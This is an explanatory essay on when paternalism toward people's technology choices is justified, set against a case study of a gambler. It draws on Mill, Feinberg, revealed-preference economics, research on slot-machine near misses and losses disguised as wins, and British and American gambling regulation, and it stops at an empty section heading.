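# When should people's choices about technology be overridden? Autonomy and protection against manipulation

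## Why letting people choose is the default, and what overriding a choice means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interference with people against their will, on the ground that it will leave them better off or keep them from harm. Its examples include governments making workers pay into a pension system, requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets and banning the sale of some drugs. Liberal thinkers have mostly opposed paternalism towards adults, or have at least asked for special reasons for it. Slot machines, betting apps and social media feeds have reopened the debate, because the companies behind them can measure what keeps a person playing or scrolling and redesign the product around it.

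Suppose that a woman, Ruth, bets on football on her phone nearly every night and usually loses more than she meant to. On Sundays she tells her sister that she wishes she bet less, and on Monday she opens the app again. She is an adult, the money is hers and nobody has lied to her about the odds. One view is that respecting Ruth means leaving her alone, since what she does on Monday is her decision. Another is that it means taking seriously what she says on Sundays, since that is when she is thinking about her life as a whole. Both views appeal to her autonomy, which is her ability to govern her own life by desires and reasons that she accepts on reflection.

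Ruth's case raises three questions. Does her betting show what she wants? Did the company manipulate her, that is, bypass or misuse her judgement instead of informing it? Would stopping her do more good than harm? Answering one does not settle the others. She might be betting against her own wishes even if nobody manipulated her, and if the company did manipulate her, a clumsy ban could still leave her worse off.

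### Mill's harm principle

The classic argument for leaving Ruth alone comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may compel an adult, by law or by the pressure of opinion, only to prevent harm to other people. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Under this rule, known as the harm principle, Ruth's sister may not force her to choose differently, but she may argue, plead and give unsolicited advice. Mill thought people should do this more than good manners allowed.

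Mill called the principle "very simple". The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, replied that it is at least two principles. The first is that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason for compulsion, and the second is that a person's own good never is. Almost nobody disputes the first, but people disagree about whether the second holds without exception.

Mill based his case for liberty on utility, in a broad sense that included people's long-term development, rather than on a natural right. His reasons are therefore claims about what tends to happen when people choose for themselves and when others choose for them. Ruth cares more about her own life than any official does, and she knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances. A legislator has to work from general presumptions, which may be false, or may not fit Ruth even when they are true of most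 people. Mill also thought that choosing forms character, because people exercise judgement, foresight and self-control only when they decide something, and these powers weaken without use, as muscles do. The argument Mill called the strongest was that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place, because the majority is judging what is good for other people and is often only expressing its own distaste. This warning is relevant to gambling, which has attracted plenty of distaste.

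According to an editor's summary of the essay, Dworkin holds that arguments from utility like these can support a presumption against interference but not an absolute bar. If officials usually get it wrong, a flat rule against interfering is the sensible policy unless someone can identify in advance the cases where they would get it right. The argument from knowledge is also weaker for some products than for others. Ruth knows best what an evening's betting feels like, but the company holds a full record of her stakes and losses, and she may never have added them up.

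Mill limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties". It does not protect children from interference, and adults must guard them against their own actions as well as against other people. (He also left out whole societies that he considered backward, an exception few people now defend.) He thought the law right to refuse to enforce a contract by which a person sells themselves into slavery. He argued that we respect a voluntary choice partly because it is evidence that the person finds the thing chosen desirable, or at least endurable. Someone who becomes a slave gives up all later choices, so their staying is not evidence that they still find slavery endurable, and respecting the original choice no longer serves the purpose that justified it.

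Mill said that these reasons applied well beyond slavery, though the ordinary need to make binding commitments limits them. They fit Ruth's case poorly. Compulsive gambling can also take away a person's later freedom, but Ruth, unlike a slave, can leave by deleting the app tomorrow morning, however hard she finds it.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill described an official who sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. The official may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, Mill wrote, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk, and the man knows of it, the official may warn him but not hold him. This last rule does not apply to children, people who are delirious, or people in a "state of excitement or absorption" that rules out proper reflection. Someone in the second hour of a betting session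 could reasonably be described as absorbed.

Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, developed this passage into a doctrine. He treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows the relevant facts and is free of coercion and compulsion. Misinformation, neurotic compulsion, excitement, drink and immaturity each make it less voluntary. Feinberg argued that when a person's choices are barely voluntary, they are "just as alien to him as the choices of someone else." The state may therefore prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, and may hold them briefly to find out whether it is. This view is called soft paternalism. Hard paternalism also allows interference for a person's own good when the choice is informed and voluntary.

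Feinberg tested the standard on a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient insists that the drug is harmless, he is making a factual mistake, and a state that backs the doctor's refusal is protecting him from his own ignorance. If he says he wants the harm, the request is so strange that the state may presume something is wrong with him, but it must let him have the drug if he can convince an impartial panel that he is calm and competent. The difficult case is a patient who says the pleasure is worth the risk. He may be acting on a considered philosophy of life, and Feinberg did not trust any state with the power to declare such a philosophy sick. Ruth could resemble the first patient or the last. If she believes she is roughly breaking even but has lost £3,000, her choice rests on a mistake. If she knows the figure and thinks the evenings were worth it, soft paternalism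 gives no reason to stop her.

A libertarian can accept all of this. John Hospers (1980), in *Libertarianism and Legal Paternalism*, starts from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's division of laws into those that protect you from other people, those that protect you from yourself and those that make you help others. Libertarians, Hospers wrote, would in general accept only laws that protect you from other people. But if Feinberg is right, stopping a seriously nonvoluntary act comes close to protecting you from other people, because it overrules no decision you have really made. Accepting this means that someone must judge how voluntary a choice is, and that judgement can be used to bring in hard paternalism under a softer name. In Feinberg's later work, a choice must be "voluntary enough", and the threshold rises with the size of the harm and with how hard it is to undo.

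A soft paternalist judges a choice by how voluntary it is when the person makes it, so later regret is not enough to justify overriding it. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, imagines young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. Their choice is still voluntary enough, so a ban for the sake of their older selves would be hard paternalism. Ruth's complaint on Sunday therefore matters to a soft paternalist as evidence about her state on Monday night. If she is thinking "I shouldn't be doing this" even as she places the bet, that is stronger evidence than a change of heart the next morning. A measure that carries out her judgement at that moment may not be paternalistic at all.

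Arneson himself thinks the case against hard paternalism fails. People sometimes voluntarily act against their settled values, and an impulsive choice may fit a person's settled character if she likes deciding impulsively, so whether a choice is voluntary doesn't settle whether it is truly hers. He also doesn't believe that any right holds regardless of the consequences. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every detail of life are both paternalistic, but the theocracy restricts self-government far more. When the restriction is slight and the harm to the person would be enormous, he considers it fanatical to refuse to intervene. That seems right about extreme cases, but it helps much less with Ruth, whose losses are real but not ruinous and whose evenings take up a fair part of her life.

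Whether Ruth's choice is a mistake also depends on whose standard is used. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* separates judgements that are mistaken by a standard within the person's own outlook, including that of her "ideal" self, from judgements that are mistaken only by a standard wholly outside it. An official who thinks gambling is a waste of a life is applying an outside standard, while one who points to what Ruth herself says she cares about is applying a standard of hers, though he may still have misread her.

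### What a choice reveals

Economists ignore Ruth's Sunday remarks and look at what she buys. Her revealed preference is what she wants, as inferred from what she chooses. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. Wong's *New theory* quotes him describing it as a new set of postulates for a theory of consumer behaviour.

The theory's central condition is that a shopper does not choose one bundle over another and then reverse that choice when she can afford both. Suppose she buys bundle *x* at prices *p* when bundle *y* would have cost no more (*p·y ≤ p·x*). If she ever buys *y* at other prices *q*, then *x* must cost more than *y* at those prices (*q·x > q·y*). Nothing in the condition refers to happiness, interests or regret.

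Yet according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson also wanted to be able to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Economists who assess policies have since relied heavily on this kind of inference: if people freely pay £20 for something, it is worth at least £20 to them, and taking it away makes them worse off.

The second idea does not follow from the first. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour Alan each have £20 a day to spend on bets or takeaway meals. On Friday, bets and meals cost £5 each, and both people buy four bets. On Saturday the minimum bet rises to £10 while meals stay at £5, and both buy two bets. Their choices pass Samuelson's test, because on Friday they chose four bets when they could have bought just two, and on Saturday they could not afford the £40 that four bets would have cost. Economists can describe both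 records with the same simple ranking, in which more bets are always better. But Alan loves his evenings of betting and would defend them to anyone, while Ruth, when calm and aware of the figures, would rather have had the meals. Closing the betting app would hurt Alan and might help Ruth, but their purchases are identical, so no calculation based on them can reveal this difference. Inferring welfare from consistency requires a further premise, that people choose what is best for them. Mill's remarks about knowledge give us a reason to think this premise is often true, but they do not show that it holds for every product.

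Another difficulty is that the same people may choose differently depending on how a choice is presented. The economist David Laibson (2010) illustrated this with American workplace pension plans. At a typical firm, about 40% of employees have joined after a year if they must sign up themselves. The share is 50% when they only have to tick a box, 70% when the employer requires everyone to state a choice, and 90% when employees are enrolled unless they opt out. If the workforces are alike, about half of employees would "reveal" a preference for saving when enrolled automatically and against it when they must sign up themselves. Laibson asked which figure shows what employees really want, and we cannot tell from the enrolment data alone.

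*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2008) listed conditions that make a gap between people's choices and their real interests more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Several of these apply to an app that sends promotions and takes money tonight that the user had budgeted for next week. Where such conditions hold, it makes sense to ask about a person's considered preference, meaning what she would want when informed, calm and not under the product's influence. Beshears and colleagues thought that what people say about their own goals should count as some evidence of this preference. They also advised giving more weight to choices made after long experience, which is good advice for products like breakfast cereal but more doubtful for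 habit-forming ones.

Giving Ruth's stated wish to gamble less "some standing" is about right. Saying it is easy and sounds respectable, and she may say it to please her sister. Her statement is better evidence of what she wants when she gives something up to act on it, and researchers have found ways to test for that with sports bettors.

### From information to a ban

Suppose that someone does want to act on Ruth's behalf. The available measures run from very mild to very strong.

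| Measure | Example on a betting app | What happens to the option |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The app shows Ruth her losses for the year before each bet | It stays, at the same cost |
| Default | New accounts start with a weekly limit that she can remove with one tap | It stays, at almost the same cost |
| Friction | Ruth must wait an hour before a new deposit arrives | It stays, but costs time |
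| Tax | A levy makes every bet dearer | It stays, but costs money |
| Cap | Nobody may stake more than £5 at once | Part of it goes |
| Ban | No company may offer the product | It goes |

Overriding a choice means making an option unavailable, harder to take or more expensive, against the chooser's present wishes. Giving people information does not override their choices, and a default that Ruth can change with one tap barely does. Friction, taxes, caps and bans do, in roughly increasing degree, though some friction, such as a month's wait, restricts Ruth more than a penny's tax.

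Mill had no objection to labelling poisons, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is poisonous. He opposed cutting the number of beer houses to reduce temptation, since it inconveniences everybody because some people drink too much. He argued that a tax meant purely to discourage drinking differs from prohibition only in degree, and is prohibition for anyone who can no longer afford the drink. He accepted taxes on drink as a way to raise revenue, because the state has to tax something. Mill and Feinberg are two of the best-known opponents of paternalism, but they would disagree about a tax on Ruth's bets. Arneson explains that Feinberg aimed his objection to hard paternalism at the criminal law, with its punishment and official condemnation, and was willing to let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking.

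In 2003 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a mild form of paternalism, which they called libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because it steers people towards what is good for them by their own standards, and libertarian because it leaves every option in place. It uses nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice that predictably alter behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentive", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them. Nudges include information, defaults and very slight friction, but not substantial taxes, caps, bans or waits long enough to make betting difficult. The encyclopedia's entry doubts that nudges are paternalism at all, since a warning label interferes with nobody's liberty, and suggests that "benevolence" would serve as well.

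Thaler and Sunstein argue, in part, that choices have to be presented in some way. The betting app already suggests a deposit to Ruth, and someone at the company picked the figure. A measure is mild if it leaves people's options open, but it can still change what many of them do. In Laibson's pension example, changing the default forbade nothing and raised enrolment from 40% to 90%. Some critics find it troubling that defaults work through inertia rather than reasons, even when the result is good.

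Sunstein later accepted measures stronger than nudges. In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) used the term "behavioral market failure" for cases where people's own errors lead them to choose against their interests, and argued that such failures can justify government action even when no one else is harmed. Because people differ and officials make mistakes, he still thought the best response was usually disclosure, a warning or a default. He left room for mandates where the benefits clearly exceed the costs, and for doing nothing where they do not. His reasons for caution are close to Mill's, but he weighs them against the benefits of intervening rather than treating them as a barrier to it.

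### Protecting Ruth, her family or the buyer from the seller

So far, the only reason considered for stopping Ruth has been her own good. There are often other reasons, and a single rule, such as a cap on stakes, may have several.

Ruth's gambling may harm her children or creditors. Mill agreed that harm to oneself spreads to other people, but he thought society could interfere on that ground only if the person had broken a definite obligation. If any such harm were enough, nothing would be private. A man who drinks or spends until he cannot support his family may deserve punishment for failing his family, and he would deserve it just as much if he had put the money into a prudent investment. If Ruth bets the rent she owes jointly with a partner, the partner has a complaint even if she chose freely and enjoyed it. Her sister, who is worried about her, has no such complaint. A government that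 relies on harm to third parties therefore needs evidence of unpaid debts and neglected children, but does not need to show that gamblers are confused about what they want.

A rule that restrains a company can be paternalistic toward its customers. If the rule keeps a product from Ruth that she wants and understands, she loses the option. Mill objected to laws that make a commodity hard to get because they infringe the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of rule "impure" paternalism. Its example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restrains manufacturers to protect smokers who, if they have the relevant information, have consented to the risk.

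Mill nevertheless thought that selling changed the case. He held that people must be free to gamble, but questioned whether they must also be free to keep a gambling house. The argument against allowing it is that the keeper profits from other people's losses and so cannot advise them impartially, and that little seems to be lost if people decide for themselves, away from anyone paid to stimulate their inclinations. Mill saw considerable force in this argument, but would not say whether it justified punishing the keeper while the gambler went free. He was firmer about alcohol, writing that dealers' interest in promoting excess was "a real evil" and justified restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise violate liberty. Sunstein adds that companies that exploit their customers' mistakes often lose out in the market, but in some markets they profit and take business from companies that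 hold back. A betting firm may therefore be unable to treat its customers fairly and still compete.

None of this shows that a seller wrongs a customer just by profiting from her weakness for the product, as a baker might. The stronger complaint is about how the seller obtained her agreement. Mill's protected sphere covers conduct that affects other people only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". If a company gets Ruth to bet by bypassing her judgement, her consent is defective, and restraining the company protects her from the company's act, which the harm principle has always allowed. So even a strict follower of Mill could support rules on how a betting app works while defending Ruth's freedom to bet. This argument depends on being able to tell a product that bypasses people's judgement from one that they simply like very much, and philosophers disagree about where manipulation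 begins.

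## Slot machines and the difference between pleasing and manipulating a player

Slot machines are a good test of where manipulation begins, because their makers write down exactly how they work. Each game has a design document, called a PAR sheet, that lists the symbols on each reel and the chance of each prize. Makers keep these documents private, but for *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, Harrigan and Dixon (2009) obtained 23 of them through a freedom of information law in Ontario, Canada, and spent about 60 hours playing the games in a casino.

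### How a machine keeps a player spinning

Slot machines pay out unpredictably. Psychologists call the rule that links an action to its rewards a schedule of reinforcement. A rat that gets a pellet on every tenth press of a lever tends to rest after each pellet. If every press instead has a one-in-ten chance of producing a pellet, the rat presses steadily and continues long after the pellets stop, because it has often gone many presses without one before. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who made these schedules famous, saw that gambling machines pay in the same random way. A random number generator decides each spin on the Ontario machines, so a player who has lost 20 times in a row has the same chance on the next spin as one who has just won, and her results give her no new reason to stop until her money runs out.

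Designers can also create near misses, which are losses that resemble wins, such as two jackpot symbols on the winning line and a third just above it. On one Ontario game, Double Diamond Deluxe, the first reel has 22 stopping places, but the computer chooses among them by picking a number from 1 to 72. Only one number puts the top symbol on the line. Five numbers stop the reel at the blank on one side of the symbol and five at the blank on the other, so the symbol appears five times as often just above the line as on it, and five times as often just below. Someone who studied the reel would guess that the symbol lands on the line once in 22 spins, but it lands there once in 72. If all three reels worked this way, three top symbols would line up once in 373,248 spins, while a player judging by the visible reels would expect once in 10,648.

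Newer video machines let people bet on many lines at once, which creates another kind of misleading result. Suppose Ruth plays Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a game with five reels and 15 lines across them, some straight and some zigzag. She bets five credits, worth five cents each, on every line, for a total of 75 credits, or $3.75. The reels stop with three clams on one of her lines, which pays 25 credits, or $1.25. Ruth has lost $2.50, but the machine draws a coloured line through the clams, counts up her 25 credits and plays the chimes that go with a win. If she had got nothing back, it would have gone quiet. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) describe this spin in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, the paper that gave such results their name.

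They also worked through all 259,440,000 possible outcomes of the game to see how often this happens.

| Lines played | Real wins | Losses disguised as wins | Plain losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

With 15 lines in play, disguised losses outnumber real wins and break up the silence of losing runs. The chance of no real win in the next ten spins is about 22% (0.858¹⁰), but the chance that all ten end in silence is only about 2% (0.674¹⁰). A player who is losing steadily therefore almost never sits through a long quiet spell that might prompt her to leave.

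Faster play increases these effects. Harrigan and Dixon timed the older machines at about 600 spins an hour and the video machines at 1,200, and found that pressing a stop button could roughly double the faster rate. They also found that identical-looking copies of Lobstermania had been approved with average paybacks from 85% to 96.2%. Someone who starts with $10 and bets $1 a spin gets about 67 spins on the lowest-paying version and 263 on the highest-paying, and she can't tell from the outside which version she is playing.

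### What the experiments found

Dixon and colleagues tested whether disguised losses affect people as wins do. They recruited 46 students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year, gave each $200 to bet with, and had them stake $3.75 a spin over two 15-minute sessions. Finger sensors measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Among the 40 students with usable readings, disguised losses produced about as much arousal as real wins, and both produced more than plain losses. However, the students' hearts slowed markedly only after real wins.

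Arousal does not show what a player believes. In a later experiment, reported in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013) had 96 slot players complete 200 spins with winning sounds and 200 without. Each set contained 28 real wins and 28 disguised losses. On average, the players guessed that they had won more than they staked on 33 spins without sound and 36 with it. Sound increased the overestimate, but it was still modest. A player who took every disguised loss for a win would have said 56, so the average player seems to have recognized most of them as losses. Players with gambling problems, or at moderate risk of them, guessed higher than the rest.

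Researchers can also weaken the illusion. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) replaced the cheerful sounds with negative ones, and players reacted to disguised losses more as they did to plain losses. The University of Waterloo's *When new players learn slot-machine tricks, they avoid gambling addiction* reports that a short explanatory video helped novices see how little they were winning. A brief experiment on novices can't establish the title's claim about addiction, but both results suggest that the effect of disguised losses depends partly on a misunderstanding.

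The evidence on near misses is weaker than their reputation suggests. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) built a simple two-reel machine. A volunteer or the computer chose a picture on the left reel, and the right reel then spun. A match paid 50p and came up on one spin in six. On two spins in six the picture stopped one place away (a near miss), and on the other three it stopped further off (a clear miss). The 40 volunteers found near misses less pleasant than clear misses. They also said they wanted to keep playing more after near misses, but only when they had chosen the picture themselves. In a scanner, 15 other people showed more activity after near misses than after clear misses in the ventral striatum and the insula, two brain regions that also responded to wins.

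People who want to keep gambling don't necessarily play for longer. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, tested how long people played. Their 178 students first made 300 plays, each costing five cents with a one-in-five chance of winning 40 cents. After that, without warning, nobody could win. Some students saw near misses where the wins would have been and others saw clear misses, but both groups made about the same number of further plays. Pigeons playing for food showed a similar result. The task used plain coloured circles and paid a profit at first, so the study may have missed an effect that real machines have.

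But Pisklak and colleagues also found a serious flaw in an often-cited experiment that had reported longer play. In the experiment's opening phase, a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, a useful clue that no ordinary slot machine gives. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies and found a similar split, with three linking near misses to longer sessions and three finding no effect on how often people gambled. Near misses probably change how a player feels, but it is much less certain that they change how long she plays.

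### The zone

Most of these experiments were short, and many used novices who were not risking their own money. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years among people whose lives revolved around the machines in Las Vegas, and described them in *Addiction by Design* (2012). *Your Book Review*, an anonymous review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, explains that her interviewees played mainly to stay in "the zone", a state in which they forgot time, worries and other people and noticed only the screen, rather than to win. Some disliked winning because it broke the rhythm. Others jammed something into the button so that the machine would play by itself.

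Nothing in the game ends this state. A chess player becomes absorbed too, but a chess game finishes, whereas a slot player can always spin again. Many of Schüll's interviewees stopped only when they ran out of money, which people in the trade call "playing to extinction". One woman, Sharon, spent four days at a casino trying to lose everything. When she got home, she found three nickels in her bedroom and drove back to lose those as well.

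Schüll also interviewed the people who made the machines. Dixon and colleagues quote one of these designers, Randy Adams, who described the player's perception as "that you're winning all the time, when you're really not". Another, Nathan Leland, said, "Positive reinforcement hides loss". These remarks matter for the charge of manipulation because they show that at least some designers understood and valued the illusion.

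The American Gaming Association, the industry's trade body, blames players, saying that "the problem is not in the products they abuse, but within the individuals." Most people who try a slot machine never end up like Sharon, and Schüll's interviews cannot show how common the zone is. But Harrigan and Dixon cite an estimate that problem gamblers supply about 60% of Ontario's slot revenue. Schüll thinks addiction arises from the interaction between a susceptible person and a particular machine, which fits this evidence better than blaming the person or the machine alone.

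### Four accounts of manipulation

Whether any of this is manipulation depends on the definition. One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counted an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This fits the speed of the machine, since nobody weighs up a $3.75 purchase every three seconds, and a player in the zone has stopped weighing anything. But many harmless influences, such as the smell of a bakery or a good drum beat, don't engage reflection either. Separating them from manipulation depends on how much reflection is sufficient, and people can disagree about how much a night out requires.

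The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a narrower account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). On this account, a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the manipulator's own standards for what that person should believe, want or feel. Iago, for example, makes Othello jealous while knowing that Othello has no reason to be. The disguised loss fits this account closely because it encourages Ruth to feel pleased when she has just lost $2.50, and the designers whom Schüll interviewed knew that pleasure was the wrong response. The weighted reel also fits, since it encourages a false belief about the odds. Random prizes on their own do not, because excitement is a reasonable response to an uncertain prize.

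Noggle's account has more trouble with the zone. Sharon had no false beliefs about money, because she was trying to lose it. A defender could answer that attention can also be faulty, and that a player who no longer notices her children's bedtime is attending to the wrong things. This is plausible, but it requires a standard for what she should notice, and that standard should be her own rather than a regulator's.

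Other philosophers see manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when someone sulks until a friend gives in. Slot machines fit this account poorly. Nobody threatens the player, and a beginner who walks away loses only the fun of the next spin. Leaving is much harder for someone who uses the machine to escape from grief or debt, but its maker usually did not cause the grief, and other escapes are just as hard to give up. A casino host who telephones a lapsed customer with offers is a clearer example of pressure than the machine is.

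Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses. The weighted reels and the identical cabinets with different paybacks are clearly covert. The disguised loss is a harder case, because the bet and the payout both appear on the screen. Ruth could subtract one from the other, though she is unlikely to notice how much the chimes discourage her from doing so. But requiring secrecy may make the definition too narrow. A player who has read Schüll's book and still cannot leave would no longer count as manipulated, although the machine affects her just as it did before.

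Three of these accounts condemn the weighted reels and, with some argument, the disguised loss. They differ on speed and absorption, which only Sunstein's clearly condemns. This difference matters in practice because a company could remove every disguised loss, weight its reels honestly, print the payback on the cabinet and still sell a machine that pays at random every three seconds. Many of the same people would probably keep playing. Anyone who wanted to restrict that machine would have to argue that its heaviest users are not choosing voluntarily, or that it does them too much harm, rather than that someone tricked them.

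### Whether all entertainment hacks the brain

Campaigners often make the charge in neuroscientific terms. In The New World's *Everyone is addicted to everything*, Joe Woof, co-leader of the British campaign The Addiction Economy, writes that digital products "hack our biochemistry" and that gambling and computer games use random rewards to encourage overuse. Brain scans like those of Clark and colleagues seem to support this, since a losing spin activated regions that respond to winning.

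But every pleasure acts on the brain. Clark and colleagues note that the reward system they studied also responds to fruit juice and to gaining a good reputation. A thriller writer ends each chapter on a cliffhanger to keep readers up past midnight, and a comedian spends years learning how long to pause before a punchline. If activating the reward system were enough to make a product manipulative, a government could restrict novels for the same reason. A scan showing that a near miss excites people therefore doesn't establish that anyone has wronged them.

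The best reply is to ask what happens when the person understands how the influence works, rather than what happens in the brain. Readers know what a cliffhanger is for, and it still works on them, usually to their delight. A magician deceives an audience that has paid a fixed price to be fooled, whereas a loss disguised as a win makes it harder for the player to tell how much the evening is costing. Once somebody explains the disguise, its effect weakens, and few players would ask for it back. They might well want to keep the rest of the entertainment. In the 2013 experiment, 66 of the 91 players who stated a preference liked the session with sounds better, and a machine could still play music for real wins.

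This reply gives a usable test that requires no neuroscience: an influence is suspect if it works because people misunderstand what is happening to them, and they would object if they understood. The test does not settle what to do about the zone, which players can still enter when they understand what is happening. Some of Schüll's interviewees valued the machine as the one place where life felt under control, and such a person may get what she came for, though it does her terrible harm. Another player may wish she had never known the feeling. These players differ in their considered preferences, and finding out what those are requires evidence about what players regret and what they would give up to be free of the machine.

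### British stake limits

Until April 2019, customers in British betting shops could stake up to £100 on roulette every 20 seconds at touch-screen machines called fixed-odds betting terminals. The Gambling Commission, the regulator, had advised a limit of £30 or less for such games, but ministers set it at £2.

The effect of a cap is easy to estimate. A player's expected loss per hour is the stake times the number of spins per hour times the house edge, which is the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average. For roulette with a single zero, the edge is 1/37, or 2.7%. The table below assumes that people play as fast as the rules allow, and that the edge is 8% for slot games in betting shops and 5% for slots online.

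| Game | Stake | Spins per hour | House edge | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting-shop roulette, before the cap | £100 | 180 | 2.7% | £486 |
| Betting-shop roulette, after the cap | £2 | 180 | 2.7% | about £10 |
| Slot game on the same terminal | £2 | 1,440 | 8% | about £230 |
| Online slot with no cap, at £20 a spin | £20 | 1,440 | 5% | £1,440 |
| Online slot, cap for adults of 25 and over | £5 | 1,440 | 5% | £360 |
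| Online slot, cap for adults under 25 | £2 | 1,440 | 5% | £144 |

The 2019 cap cut the expected loss by 98% for someone who kept playing roulette at the maximum stake. But the same terminals offered slot games, which already had a £2 limit and ran eight times as fast. A customer who used to stake £20 on roulette could expect to lose about £97 an hour, and could lose more than twice as much by switching to the slot games. A stake limit only limits losses if it also accounts for the speed of play and the house edge.

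Betting shops' machine takings fell sharply after the cut, and the bookmaker William Hill announced plans to close about 700 shops. Some of the play moved to the slot games. Paddy Power and Betfred soon introduced new roulette-style games with much higher stakes, but withdrew them when the regulator objected. Shops traded normally under the cap for only a short time before the pandemic closed them in March 2020, so it is hard to say how much gambling the cap prevented and how much it moved elsewhere.

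Online slots in Great Britain had no legal stake limit until 2025. The Gambling Commission introduced a £5 limit on 9 April and a £2 limit for players aged 18 to 24 on 21 May. The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* said the aim was to make it harder for people already suffering harm to run up "runaway losses". Ministers justified the lower limit partly by saying that young adults' judgement of risk is still developing and that many are managing money for the first time. Those are soft paternalist reasons, but age is a rough guide to how voluntary a choice is, and a desperate 50-year-old can still stake £5 when a careful 24-year-old can't stake £3.

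The early figures are mixed. The Gambling Commission reported that in the fourth quarter under the new limits, the average loss per session was £3.82, down from £4.01 a year earlier, and the average session had 124 spins, down from 136, though some operators had changed how they measured a session. Total losses on slots rose 12% to £773 million, spins rose 7% to 25.1 billion, and monthly active accounts rose 6% to 4.8 million. These totals imply that the average loss per spin rose slightly, from about 2.9p to 3.1p, and the average monthly loss per account rose from about £51 to £54.

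With a 5% edge, a loss of 3.1p a spin means an average stake of roughly 60p, so most spins were probably always well below the limit. The cap was for the few players who staked £20 or £50 at a time. National averages can hide a large fall in these players' losses, or a move to other products such as online roulette and blackjack, which the limits do not cover. Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*, reported that operators' takings from all online casino games grew 14.8% in 2025/26, to £5.7 billion, while takings from online betting fell 6.6%. These totals do not show who switched to what. The Gambling Commission says an official evaluation that covers the stake limits should produce its first findings by the end of 2026. The most useful finding would be how much the heaviest losers now lose across all their gambling. A limit on total losses, like Norway's, restricts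 these losses directly.

Neither cap prevents deception. A machine with a £2 limit can still play a fanfare when it pays back 50p, and a customer who understood the odds and enjoyed £50 roulette has lost that option even though nobody tricked him into it. Britain has separate rules against the tricks. Since October 2021 the regulator has barred online slots from celebrating a return no bigger than the stake, spinning faster than once every 2.5 seconds and playing automatically. These rules interfere much less with what players want, since few would choose to have their losses celebrated. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* concluded that the rules appeared to have reduced the intensity of play, even as slots became more popular.

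Machines in physical venues are following more slowly. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Research Says Available Information Is Not Informed Choice*, reported that the regulator's 2026 research found a gap between information being available and players feeling informed. From June 2027, new machines in the main high-street and casino categories must offer limits on time and losses, show the player's net position on the screen, and have no turbo or stop buttons that speed up play (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*). The net-position display would have shown Ruth that she was $2.50 down while the chimes were still playing. Machines already in use are exempt from these rules.

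## Sports betting on phones and the limits of revealed preference

A sports bet is placed on a real match at odds the app shows, and someone who judges teams better than the bookmaker can in principle win. It has none of a slot machine's weighted reels or fanfare for losses. If people bet more than they would on reflection, it is most likely because they overrate their own judgement or because the app is always within reach. Economists have been able to study both explanations in the United States, where legal sports betting went from almost nonexistent to available on millions of phones within a few years.

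A 1992 federal law banned sports betting nearly everywhere except Nevada. New Jersey's voters approved legal betting in 2011, and the state challenged the federal law in court. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the law in *Murphy v. NCAA*, ruling that it took away powers that the Constitution leaves to the states. Congress could then have regulated gambling directly, but did not. Since the ruling, 39 states have legalised sports betting in some form. According to Stanford IFDM's policy brief *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), Americans bet about $165 billion on sports in 2025, seven and a half times as much as in 2020.

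Most of this betting happens on phones, through apps that check a person's age and whether she is in a state where betting is legal. In *Sports Betting Across Borders*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Goss and Mangrum (2026) estimated that legalisation raised spending with sportsbooks, the companies that take the bets, about tenfold. Only about 3% of the population took up betting as a result, counting anyone who deposited money in an account at least once in a quarter.

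### Whether betting is ordinary consumption

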